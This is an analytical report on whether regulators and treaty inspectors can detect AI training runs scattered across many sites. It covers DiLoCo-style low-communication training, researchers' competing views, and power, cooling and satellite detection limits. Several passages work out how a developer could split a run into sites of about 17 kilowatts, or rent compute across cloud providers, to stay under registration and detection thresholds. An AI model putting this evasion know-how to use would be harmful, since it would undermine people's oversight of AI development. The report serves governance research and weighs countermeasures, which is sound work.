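# Can regulators and treaty verifiers detect distributed AI training runs?

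## What regulators can observe, and how scattered training works

Compute governance is the regulation of AI through the chips and data centres needed to train and run it. It is appealing largely because compute is visible. People can copy a dataset or an algorithm without leaving much trace, whereas chips are physical objects that take up space, use electricity and come from very few factories. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that outsiders can detect large-scale compute, its owners can deny others access, its quantity is measurable, and its supply chain runs through a handful of companies. A government could therefore require developers to report large training runs (the long computations that turn data into a working model), and states could agree to limit them, with some hope of detecting violations.

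Sastry and colleagues cautioned in a footnote that detectability might weaken if training across many data centres or on lower-quality chips became more viable. Three months earlier, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) had published *DiLoCo*, a method for training one model on distant groups of chips that exchange very little data, and engineers have kept improving it. A scattered run is a training run split across separate sites, whoever owns them. Whether regulators and treaty inspectors could find one depends on which outward signs of training remain when the work is split.

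### Why a conventional run is easy to see

Frontier training runs, which produce the most advanced models, usually take place at a single enormous site. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes one in New Albany, Ohio, where Meta trained its Muse models. Its several buildings hold hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, connected by miles of fibre so that they work as one machine. Meta describes the site as gigawatt-scale and plans to expand it to about a million GPUs. Even the smaller clusters that Sastry and colleagues considered in 2024 were conspicuous. They calculated that one Amazon cluster of 20,000 chips would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and estimated that such facilities cost up to several billion dollars and involve a complicated permit process.

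An outward sign of a training run that someone outside it can observe is a signature. The main ones are these:

- Power and heat: 10,000 H100s (Nvidia's widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024) draw about 10 megawatts continuously, by the estimate of Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, and the site has to get rid of all of it as heat.
- Buildings: satellites can photograph large halls and cooling towers, and builders need permits.
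- Chip purchases: few firms make advanced AI chips, so most sales pass through a small number of order books.
- Cloud rental records: a developer who rents chips leaves accounts, invoices and usage data with the provider.
- Network traffic: sites that train one model together must send each other updates, and network operators can measure volumes and addresses.
- Staff: a large project needs engineers and technicians, any of whom may talk to an inspector or turn whistleblower.

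Most data centres mix AI with other work, as Sastry and colleagues pointed out, so finding one does not reveal what it is computing or which model is involved. Measurements on site can help. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) shows that a passive power meter can detect synchronous training, in which the chips compute and exchange results in step, even when the operator has declared the work as inference (running a finished model for users). But inspectors have to know about a site before they can install a meter there.

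Splitting a run across sites affects these signs differently. Each site uses less power, gives off less heat and takes up less space than a single large site would. The number of chips to buy stays the same, since ten sites with 1,000 chips each need as many as one site with 10,000. Rental records also add up to the same total, although each provider may hold too few to notice anything. Staff numbers probably rise a little, since each site needs someone to look after it. Splitting the run also creates traffic between sites, which a single-site run doesn't have.

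### How much computing a large run takes

Analysts measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. *Estimation*, the method notes of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models and hardware, counts a combined multiply-and-add as two FLOP. The total FLOP in a run is easy to confuse with chip speed, which is measured in FLOP per second.

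Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does this by dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100. The rate for Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Real performance can differ from these on-paper specifications.

Take a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. The figure is common in proposals for international agreements: among those that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, one would prohibit runs above it and two would license them. According to *Hardware Assumptions and Units*, an H100 peaks at about 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other, so real runs reach only a fraction of the peak. Assume 40 per cent:

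989 × 10¹² × 0.40 ≈ 3.96 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for each chip

10²⁵ ÷ (3.96 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or about 293,000 chip-days

So 10,000 H100s finish the job in 29 days, 3,000 take a little over three months, and 1,000 take nearly ten. The utilisation figure is a judgement, but a different choice does not change these times much. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* assumes 30 per cent for a very large run, which would lengthen the 29 days to 39. A worked example from the European Commission, reproduced in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, equates 370,000 H100-hours with 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which implies 49 per cent utilisation and would shorten the 29 days to 24.

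Frontier runs are much larger than this. Epoch AI puts the training compute for Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model, at around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 40 per cent utilisation, that would take roughly 146,000 H100s running for 100 days, or 10,000 running for four years.

None of this arithmetic depends on where the chips are. What has kept them in one place is their need to communicate.

### Ordinary data-parallel training

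A model is a long list of numbers, its parameters, and training adjusts them until the model predicts its data well. The simplest way to share that work among many chips is data parallelism:

1. Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model, identical to all the others.
2. Each group takes a different share of the next batch of data and computes a gradient, which gives for every parameter the direction and size of the change that would reduce the error on that share.
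3. The groups exchange their gradients and average them.
4. Every group applies the same averaged change, which leaves the copies identical again.
5. The groups move on to the next batch.

The exchange of gradients is the main bottleneck, because it includes a number for every parameter, happens after every batch, and in the basic version makes every group of chips wait until it finishes. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) gives an example in which a batch takes four seconds to process and the exchange takes one, so the chips lose 20 per cent of their time. Over the public internet, where the exchange might take a minute, the same chips would do useful work for 4 seconds in every 64, or 6.25 per cent of the time. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model like DeepSeek v3, which has 671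 billion parameters, this way over home internet connections would take about 5,000 years.

Because of step 3, developers put the chips in one building, or in neighbouring buildings connected by a lot of fibre, which creates a concentrated site visible to satellites.

### DiLoCo

DiLoCo is short for Distributed Low-Communication training, and it comes from Google DeepMind. Douillard and colleagues kept the idea of one copy of the model per group and changed how often the groups talk. Each group, which can be a whole site, goes through the following cycle:

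1. Every site starts from the same shared model, θ.
2. Each site trains its own copy on its own data for H steps, without contacting the others. After that the copies have drifted apart, and site i holds θᵢ.
3. Each site computes its accumulated change, θ − θᵢ, and sends it off.
4. The system averages the changes from all k sites: Δ = (1/k) × Σ(θ − θᵢ).
5. A second, "outer" optimiser uses Δ to update the shared model. It applies momentum, which means that it carries over part of the direction of earlier rounds. Every site receives the new shared model and returns to step 2.

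The accumulated change contains one number per parameter, as a gradient does, so each message is about as big as in ordinary data parallelism. DiLoCo sends one every H steps instead of every step, which cuts total traffic by a factor of about H.

In their main experiment, Douillard and colleagues used eight workers that exchanged updates every 500 steps (H = 500), or 128 times over 64,000 steps. The resulting model had a perplexity of 15.02, against 15.30 for ordinary data-parallel training with the same amount of compute. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Raising H from 50 to 1,000 increased perplexity by only 2.9 per cent. However, the models were tiny by current standards, at 60 to 400 million parameters, and the method becomes less efficient as the number of sites grows.

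In Kryś and colleagues' internet example, exchanges every 500 steps occur about 33 minutes apart and raise the share of time the chips spend on useful work from 6.25 per cent to over 97 per cent.

The factor of H reduces total traffic but not peak traffic. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) notes that every site still has to send a full-sized update at each exchange. Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 refinement, lowers the peak by dividing the model into fragments and exchanging them at staggered times. The 2026 version also removes the need for sites to keep in step. A central synchroniser merges updates once enough sites have reported, and the others catch up later. This was designed for resilience, since one broken machine can hold up everything else in a tightly coupled run. But it also makes training less synchronised, which leaves anyone trying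 to detect it with a less regular pattern to look for than in a conventional run.

Low-communication training does not reduce the amount of computing. The run would still take 293,000 chip-days, and probably more. Kryś and colleagues argue for this reason that chips still matter under the new methods, and they expect chip export controls to remain valuable. Basic DiLoCo also needs a full copy of the model at every site, which limits how small a site can be, although some developers have begun to split the model itself between computers.

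Reinforcement learning is even easier to distribute. In this later stage of training, a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from those that score well. Kryś and colleagues estimate that there can be a thousand passes through the model for each update of its parameters. Computers that only generate attempts need to send back only the attempts and their scores. As this stage takes up a larger share of total compute, more of the training can be done over slow connections.

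### Who runs the sites, and how big they are

Kryś and colleagues proposed separate names for two kinds of training that they said policy discussion was lumping together. In distributed training, one central entity runs the work across physically distant pools of compute, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. Decentralised training uses computers that a community contributes, with no central coordinator; their example is INTELLECT-1, which the startup Prime Intellect trained with many contributors on several continents. Both kinds use the same underlying methods, but the difference that matters to a regulator is whether there is somebody to question, fine or order to stop.

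The boundary is less clear in practice than the definitions suggest. Kryś and colleagues acknowledged in mid-2025 that no training protocol was yet fully decentralised, so the existing projects still had organisers. Others also use the terms differently. Engineers have long called any run on more than one GPU "distributed", while Epoch AI uses "decentralized" for training in which one company links its own data centres.

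Classifying runs by ownership also leaves out the size of the sites, which matters at least as much to someone studying satellite images. Scattered runs fall into three types when classified by both ownership and site size.

Large companies that scatter their training runs mostly use a few very large sites. They do so to get enough electricity. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers*, describes the biggest clusters outgrowing what one location can power and cool. These companies do not necessarily need DiLoCo, because they can afford fast private links. NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart at over 96 per cent of single-site speed. Epoch AI sketched a 10-gigawatt run across 23 American sites, connected by 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre, and found that the network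 would add less than 1 per cent to the cost of building the data centres. The smallest site would draw 300 megawatts, so all of them would be as easy to see as conventional data centres. Low-communication methods make the links cheaper. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing internet links between data centres can more or less supply.

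People who design treaty verification worry more about many small sites under one owner. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) lists training spread over many smaller clusters among the things that would make undeclared computers hard to find. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) concludes that verifiers should track chips rather than data centres. It cites an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide with more than 10 megawatts of capacity, any of which might have room for part of a run, and notes that chips do about 1.6 times more work per watt each year. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at around 10 megawatts. The 10,000 H100s in the earlier calculation would be right at that limit on one site, and splitting them across ten would put each site far below it. A developer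 could also rent modest amounts of computing from several cloud companies at once instead of buying chips. This would be a case of compute structuring, which means splitting a run into parts that each fall below a reporting threshold.

An open network of contributors has no single owner. Its sites range from small data centres to personal computers, all on ordinary internet connections. Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Pluralis Research have each trained models with billions of parameters on such networks. One of these models, INTELLECT-1, took about 6 × 10²² FLOP by Epoch AI's count, less than a hundredth of the 10²⁵ run worked out above. At the end of 2025, the largest pre-training runs on open networks were about a thousand times smaller than the largest frontier runs.

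## Three views on whether scattered training escapes detection

Lennart Heim and colleagues write in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), that the chips needed to train an advanced model "cannot be acquired or used inconspicuously". Scattered training mostly challenges the claim about use, because a developer still has to acquire the chips.

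Researchers disagree about how much scattered training matters. Some think compute governance was a poor idea from the start, or will soon stop working. Others reply that anyone who can afford a large run is too big to hide. A few accept that small sites are nearly undetectable but think regulators could track the chips instead.

### Scattering removes the basis of compute governance

Milton Mueller, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology who has studied control of the internet for decades, doubts that AI is a separate thing to govern. In *Rethinking AI Governance*, Mueller (2024) argues that what people call AI is a worldwide system of computing devices, networks, data and software that has been growing since the 1940s. He argues that its applications are too varied, and too hard to tell apart from other computing, for anyone to define where AI begins and ends. In his view, governing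 AI would therefore mean controlling chips, cloud providers, data, software and the internet. Mueller thinks such controls would damage free expression and competition, and would need a central power that no state has.

He gave the example of the Chinese model DeepSeek in an interview with Justin Hendrix (2025), *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us About the Future of Tech Policy*. A government may not want DeepSeek in its country, but the model is open and anyone can copy it, so it is already there.

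In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic said that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. Mueller's research group responded within days in the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026). The group argued that a pause would need every government and every computer firm to comply. The United States, China, Russia and others would not trust each other enough to stop, would not want foreign inspectors looking at their best hardware, and would each gain by cheating. The group also recalled its own attempt to promote a neutral international body for attributing cyberattacks. The main difficulty was getting rival states to join, since people already knew well enough what such a body should do.

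Mueller's argument does not depend on DiLoCo or any other training method. The Internet Governance Project argues that even if inspectors could reliably detect violations, nobody could force a large state to stop. It adds that a working pause would involve surveillance and control of computing worldwide.

Scattered training weakens the standard reply to Mueller, which is that regulators don't need to watch all computing because only a few very large buildings matter. If a large run can take place in ordinary buildings over ordinary connections, regulators have to watch much more, and compute governance starts to look like the surveillance Mueller objects to.

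Developers of open training networks supply the technical half of the case. Alexander Long (2024), in *Decentralized Training Looms*, set out the position of Pluralis Research. Long's claim was that "no core technical blocker" prevents training on loosely connected consumer machines, and he took on four common objections:

- Connections are too slow. Researchers had already trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model over links of 200 megabits per second at roughly half the normal speed, and Long expected heavier compression to remove most of the penalty.
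- Home computers are too small. One layer of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 takes up about 2 gigabytes, which fits on a consumer graphics card, so many machines can hold a large model between them.
- It will always cost more. Scattered machines need no special cooling and can use cheap power in out-of-the-way places. In any case, Long thinks that users will choose the best model, not the one that was cheapest to train.
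- Nobody could gather enough machines. Bitcoin miners drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, some seventy times what the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024 would draw.

Long claimed that engineers can solve this, not that they already had. He called the remaining barriers "assailable" and left several problems for later, including how to pay contributors, how to check their work and where to find the training data. Pluralis wants a public network that no company or government controls, so he was not writing about secret runs. A regulator could find such a network and still have no way to stop it, a problem that Kryś and colleagues call the erosion of "shutdownability".

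A narrower warning comes from computer engineering. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Samar Ansari (2026) reviewed 20 proposed mechanisms for monitoring AI hardware or enforcing rules on it, and counted distributed training among the main threats to the whole approach. Software can recognise AI training from a data centre's power and network use with 95 per cent accuracy when the operator cooperates. The accuracy falls when a customer divides the work among several cloud providers, and nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who are trying to evade it. Limits on how fast chips may communicate outside an approved group also become less useful as training needs less communication.

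The mechanisms that would help most are the furthest from ready. One is a meter built into the chip that counts its operations wherever the chip is. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such hardware, and another four years before enough of the world's chips have it. A programme that started in 2026 would finish between late 2031 and 2034. The plan also relies on a few firms continuing to make nearly all advanced chips, and Ansari thinks their dominance is fading over a similar period.

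Ansari does not share Mueller's conclusion and wants governments to fund the missing hardware while they still can. The review also contains a fair answer to Mueller. The United States already restricts exports of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, without taking control of the whole digital economy. The restrictions have had some success, despite some smuggling. Mueller is right that the components of AI are everywhere, but compute governance relies on the one that is hardest to make.

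### A large run still gives itself away

Heim and Konstantin Pilz, another compute governance researcher, think the fears are overstated. They spoke to Transformer, an AI policy news site, in March 2025, and *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* sets out their case. Their first argument is that only around a dozen companies own enough data centres for a frontier run, even if each combined all its locations. A regulator can ask each company what chips it has bought, and it makes little difference whether they then go to one building or thirty.

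A developer who isn't on the list could rent computing power, but cloud companies know who their largest customers are. If a developer split a training run across several providers, a government scheme for sharing that customer information could link the parts.

The remaining option is to build in secret, which Transformer considers unlikely. Chips and suitable sites are scarce, and each data centre would still be too big to conceal. Even if a developer could make the sites small enough, connecting them would take large amounts of fibre-optic cable, and people notice construction on that scale. Detection should also get easier with time, because future models will need perhaps ten times as much computing, and ten times as many chips are harder to hide.

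The ownership argument is the strongest of these because it does not depend on how the sites communicate. The fibre argument is weak against low-communication training. The article itself mentions DiLoCo and acknowledges that reinforcement learning may remove the need for both large facilities and big fibre links. Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, told Transformer that researchers did not yet understand this kind of training well. The sharing scheme was a proposal, so part of the reassurance depended on governments doing something new.

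Heim and Pilz mainly considered companies. Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI examined the open networks in December 2025 and partly agreed with Long. After reviewing the methods for saving bandwidth, Sevilla concluded that combining them could probably support a frontier-scale run over the internet, but he doubted that anyone would assemble the necessary computers this decade.

The doubt needs some defending, because the largest training runs on open networks have grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. Epoch AI calculates that if both trends continued, the networks would catch up in about five and a half years, around the middle of 2031. That is slightly before the earliest date at which enough chips would have meters under Ansari's timetable.

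Sevilla expects the growth to slow first. The largest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, simulated proteins for medical research and peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. At that rate, 100 days of training would total about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well short of the frontier. The companies with the most chips have little reason to join an open network, since they can afford data centres that work better. Even a network that matched the frontier in raw computing would lose some of it to the methods that save bandwidth.

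Sevilla and Long both use Bitcoin as a comparison. Long measured it by electricity use, which makes it look far larger than any AI company's computing. Sevilla measured it by cost, valuing the mining equipment and infrastructure at about $30 billion, roughly the price of a single gigawatt-scale AI site. Mining machines cost much less per watt than AI chips, so cost is a better guide to what a network could assemble. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale site could support a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about six times its figure for Grok 4. Incentives like those that built Bitcoin could in principle pay for a frontier run, though nobody has shown that they would.

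A more basic problem with relying on the size of the frontier is that regulators usually enforce a fixed compute threshold, such as 10²⁵ FLOP. A network as large as Folding@home at its peak would pass that in about 50 days. The argument that bigger models are harder to hide has the same weakness, because it applies to developers at the frontier, while a fixed threshold gets easier to cross every year as chips improve. Sevilla concedes much of this. He writes that open networks limit which models regulation can reach, at least where enforcement assumes that training happens in large data centres, and he does not expect these networks to trail far behind the frontier.

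### Small sites are hard to find, but chips and people are not

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Robi Rahman (2026) starts from much more pessimistic assumptions than Heim and Pilz but recommends some of the same remedies. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. Rahman imagines a well-funded developer who wants to break the rules and a regulator who is searching for the run with satellite images, power and water records, internet monitoring and physical inspections. Rahman also assumes the strictest registration rule in the literature, which requires owners to report any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents.

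Rahman finds that a developer could, at least on paper, escape detection by scattering a training run across many sites. The run could exceed every training threshold now in law or under discussion while each site stayed below every registration threshold. In Rahman's model, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about $31 million of hardware, and one of 10²⁶ FLOP needs $3.8 billion. Both estimates extrapolate beyond the largest published run using DiLoCo's methods, Covenant-72B, which took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about a twentieth of 10²⁵. Rahman considers the general finding robust but the exact numbers above 10²⁶ FLOP very uncertain.

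But hiding a run in this way creates new evidence. The developer has to obtain extra chips to make up for the lost efficiency, and has to staff hundreds of locations. The more thinly a developer spreads a run to defeat satellites, the more exposed it becomes to a chip registry or an informant. Rahman's recommendations build on this:

- A registry would record who holds each AI chip and every transfer. Ideally the chips would also prove roughly where they are, by answering signals from servers at known locations. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay puts a limit on how far away a chip can be.
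- Informants would receive rewards and protection. The model is the American securities regulator, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties.
- Registration rules would count a cluster's memory as well as its speed, which would force evaders to use more sites.
- Inspectors would visit suspected sites at short notice. Evidence from one site may lead to the others, although Rahman advises visiting them together, because newer training methods can carry on after losing a few.

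Rahman rejects two other ideas: capping internet speeds, which would burden everyone, and monitoring traffic, which would probably fail because most traffic is encrypted and the volumes involved are not unusual.

Whether these measures are enough depends on who is hiding the training run. Rahman rates the registry and the whistleblower scheme as highly effective against companies and private groups. Against a state, Rahman rates no measure above medium, and rates whistleblowing low because one country's rewards do little for an insider in another. The paper's claim that the combination leaves no loopholes therefore seems too strong. Another weakness is that current hardware has no location checks, and many of the chips already sold will never have them.

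Koopmanschap and Barten (July 2026) are less hopeful about this last problem. They start from the principle that inspectors must control any computing capacity large enough to violate an agreement. This gives inspectors three tasks: keep monitored chips from being misused, keep new chips from going anywhere unmonitored, and find chips that are already hidden. For each task, they look for the facility size at which the available methods stop working, which they call the enforcement breaking point.

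Finding hidden chips is the first method to fail as sites become too small to stand out. Tracking new chips has no such limit, because inspectors can follow each chip from the factory, no matter how few chips a violation would take. One company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, one fabricates almost all advanced processors, and three make the fast memory those processors use. If tracking failed altogether, states could halt production.

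A treaty with good chip tracking would therefore need to search for hidden chips only once, when it began, but that search would have to succeed. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million existing chips may have no traceable owner. They also found that eight proposals for international agreements pay more attention to monitoring known facilities than to the other two tasks. An agreement built that way would cover only the computing that its members chose to declare.

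The paper covers technical feasibility but not Mueller's main objections, which concern law, commerce, sovereignty, and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Someone could accept all its technical claims and still agree with him that the states concerned will never sign up.

### The facts they disagree about

Better detection would not resolve Mueller's doubts about enforcement. Most of the other disagreements are about five questions that evidence can help settle.

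- How small a site can an outsider see? Transformer's case assumes that every data centre in a scattered run would be too big to keep secret. Koopmanschap and Barten put the practical limit near 10,000 H100-equivalents, and the sites in Rahman's scenario are about 600 times smaller than that.
- Does the traffic between sites show? Heim and Pilz's case relies on fibre construction that anyone could notice. Rahman and Long think ordinary internet connections will do.
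- Can anyone account for the chips? Both the optimists and the reformers need the answer to be yes, but they differ on how much governments must change first. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave consumer graphics cards out of their analysis, and those are the machines that Long hopes to use.
- What does hiding cost? If it needs billions of dollars, only the companies on Heim and Pilz's list could try it, along with some states. If tens of millions will do, the list is much longer.
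- Does secrecy last? Rahman allows a run up to two years and accepts that the risk of exposure grows with every month and every employee. A regulator who learns of the run only after it ends can punish the developer, but the model will already exist.

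## Power and heat at small sites

Splitting a training run across more buildings divides its power use and heat among them. Whether an outsider notices any one building depends mostly on the size of that building's share.

### How researchers find large data centres

Epoch AI's *Data Centers*, the most detailed public catalogue of large AI sites, lists 96 of them. Together they have 15.1 gigawatts of power capacity for computing equipment, or 19.6 gigawatts including cooling and other overheads. New York City's peak demand, for comparison, is 11 gigawatts. The average site has about 157 megawatts of capacity for computing equipment, and the largest, an Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, has just over 1,000.

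According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the researchers usually start their search for data centres with a company announcement, a news story or a social media post, and then turn to satellite images. After the New York Times reported on Amazon data centres in Mississippi, they scanned Madison County, noticed a large area of cleared land, and recognised buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus, they found Amazon and Microsoft sites that they hadn't known about.

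From above, a large data centre looks like a warehouse or factory, but it has cooling units with fans on the roof or around the walls, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. The generators usually burn diesel, so the operator needs an air quality permit, and the application may include the number and capacity of the generators, the owner's name and blueprints. Researchers sometimes also use thermal images from drones to check whether a site has started running.

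Analysts can also estimate a site's size from its cooling equipment. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, and calculated 210.5 megawatts of cooling capacity. A permit listed almost exactly the same figure. Misidentifying the equipment can cause large errors. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

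Infrared satellites offer another clue. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests looking for buildings whose temperature stays within a narrow range all day, because the chips inside run and need cooling around the clock. Satellite resolution limits this method. The thermal camera on Landsat 8, a public satellite, has pixels 100 metres across, so a building of 2,000 square metres would fill a fifth of one. A newer commercial satellite, HotSat-2, resolves 3.5 metres, which is enough to detect a warm roof but not to identify the source of the heat.

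Epoch AI estimates that its catalogue covers 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity as of 3 December 2026, with a range of 30 to 79 per cent. Koopmanschap and Barten's July paper put an earlier version's coverage at 15 per cent. Neither figure is a detection rate. The catalogue leaves out most sites that opened before 2024 and gives priority to the biggest, so much of the missing capacity has just not been catalogued, and the owners of the sites it does include had mostly announced them. Epoch AI acknowledges that it may have missed a significant amount of computing in data centres below 100 megawatts. Some large buildings are also harder to identify, because Amazon's standard design lacks the main sign, obvious outdoor fans, and can still hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

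The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that satellite photographs are much better for following construction at a known site than for finding an unknown one. They can also reveal exaggerated claims of progress. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete, but images from that month showed unfinished foundations. The study deals mainly with sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, and it warns that smaller ones may occupy existing buildings with no clear visual signs.

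### Dividing 10 megawatts

The 10,000 H100s in the earlier calculation would finish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month and draw roughly 10 megawatts. An American home averages about 1.2 kilowatts over the year, and a large supermarket perhaps 250. Ignoring the extra chips that a scattered run needs, the same load divides as follows:

| Number of sites | H100-equivalents at each | Draw at each | Equivalent in homes |
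|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10 MW | 8,300 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1 MW | 830 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 kW | 83 |
| 600 | 17 | 17 kW | 14 |

With ten sites, each uses as much power as four supermarkets. With a hundred, each uses less than half as much as one supermarket, and with 600, a site's power use would not stand out in a small block of flats. The last row is close to the registration threshold of 16 H100-equivalents that Rahman assumed. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains that this threshold comes from a treaty proposed by Rahman's colleagues at MIRI. Dividing 10,000 H100-equivalents by 16 gives 625 sites, each just within the limit.

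The figure of one kilowatt per H100-equivalent is approximate. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) puts the draw of 100,000 actual H100s at about 150 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts each, including servers and network switches. Newer chips need less power for the same work. Epoch AI's figures for Colossus 2, the SpaceXAI site in Memphis, come to 0.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The single site in the table might therefore draw between 8.5 and 15 megawatts, depending on its hardware.

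If chips continue to do 1.6 times as much work per watt each year, a site that can power 10,000 H100-equivalents today could power about 41,000 in three years, enough to complete the 10²⁵ FLOP run in a week. A satellite that reliably detects 10-megawatt sites would still detect them just as well, but each site it missed could do four times as much computation.

A distributed run can still use large sites. In Epoch AI's sketch of a 10-gigawatt run, the 23 data centres would stand beside existing gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with between 300 and 800 megawatts of spare capacity. Even the smallest site would be thirty times the size that Koopmanschap and Barten consider reliably detectable. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses until they need more power than one place can supply. Large developers therefore have little commercial reason to split their runs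 among sites small enough to avoid detection.

### Where detection stops working

Koopmanschap and Barten followed the signs of a data centre down from 10,000 H100-equivalents to 100. Their argument rests mainly on cooling.

A site with 10,000 chips has to get rid of 10 megawatts of heat, normally with cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Such equipment makes economic sense only above about 5 to 10 megawatts. The computers would fit into a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, and buildings that small rarely have cooling towers. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have them, but only 3 per cent of smaller ones do. The site can therefore be detected because it has an unusual amount of cooling for its size.

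A one-megawatt data centre, with about 1,000 chips, typically uses air-cooled chillers instead of cooling towers. These are long boxes on the roof or beside the building, and hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-sized offices use the same ones. The computers at a 100-chip site fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary packaged air conditioning, a type found on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings. Aircraft and drones can take sharper pictures than satellites, but they also photograph only the outside.

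The evidence for a limit at 10 megawatts is weaker than the reasoning for it. The evidence comes from a single program for recognising data centres, which Joshua Clymer published in 2025. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). Four sites are very few, and none was between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the limit could lie anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten note that more effort, or an intelligence agency's equipment, might reveal smaller facilities. Their cooling argument suggests that such improvements would still not detect sites anywhere near as small as 100 H100-equivalents, because at that size there is nothing unusual to photograph.

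All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide. Without concealment, Koopmanschap and Barten expect outsiders to find most facilities down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents and far fewer below that. With concealment, they cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000, although they think hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. They base this on a count of chips and did not test any method of disguise. Of 20.2 million AI chips produced, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to an owning company. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million untraceable chips. That figure sets a very loose ceiling on the largest possible hidden cluster. They describe concealment as under-investigated, which seems right. Their range reflects how little is known, and nobody has shown that a facility of 100,000 H100-equivalents could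 stay hidden.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that data centres contain many specialised components besides chips, so suppliers' records could lead inspectors to an undeclared site. This should work best for large facilities. A supplier has reason to question an order of cooling towers for a small building, but an order for an air-cooled chiller would look ordinary because hotels buy them too.

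### How many buildings would inspectors have to visit?

A small site is hard to find partly because so many ordinary buildings look like it. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kilowatts. A steady load of 100 kilowatts is also typical of mid-sized businesses with refrigeration, telecoms equipment or round-the-clock operations, and their paper puts the number of comparable commercial customers in the United States in the millions.

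Suppose a regulator is looking for the 100-site version of the run among one million ordinary buildings, using a screening method that flags 90 per cent of the hidden sites and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other buildings. These rates are invented because Koopmanschap and Barten give no false-alarm rate for any method.

100 × 0.90 = 90 hidden sites flagged

1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10,000 ordinary buildings flagged

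90 ÷ 10,090 ≈ 0.9 per cent of the flags are correct

Inspectors working through the list in random order would need about 111 visits, on average, to reach the first hidden site. A determined government could manage that, and evidence there might lead to the other sites.

These error rates are very optimistic for a site with no distinctive cooling. If the method flagged half of the hidden sites and 10 per cent of the ordinary buildings, inspectors would need about 1,960 visits to find the first hidden site. If it did no better than chance, which is roughly what Koopmanschap and Barten expect at this size, they would need 9,900. By contrast, a search for one 10-megawatt site among 1,325 similar facilities would produce only about 13 false alarms at the original false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Dividing the run among 600 sites would give inspectors six times as many to find, but each would use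 about 17 kilowatts, and more ordinary buildings use that amount.

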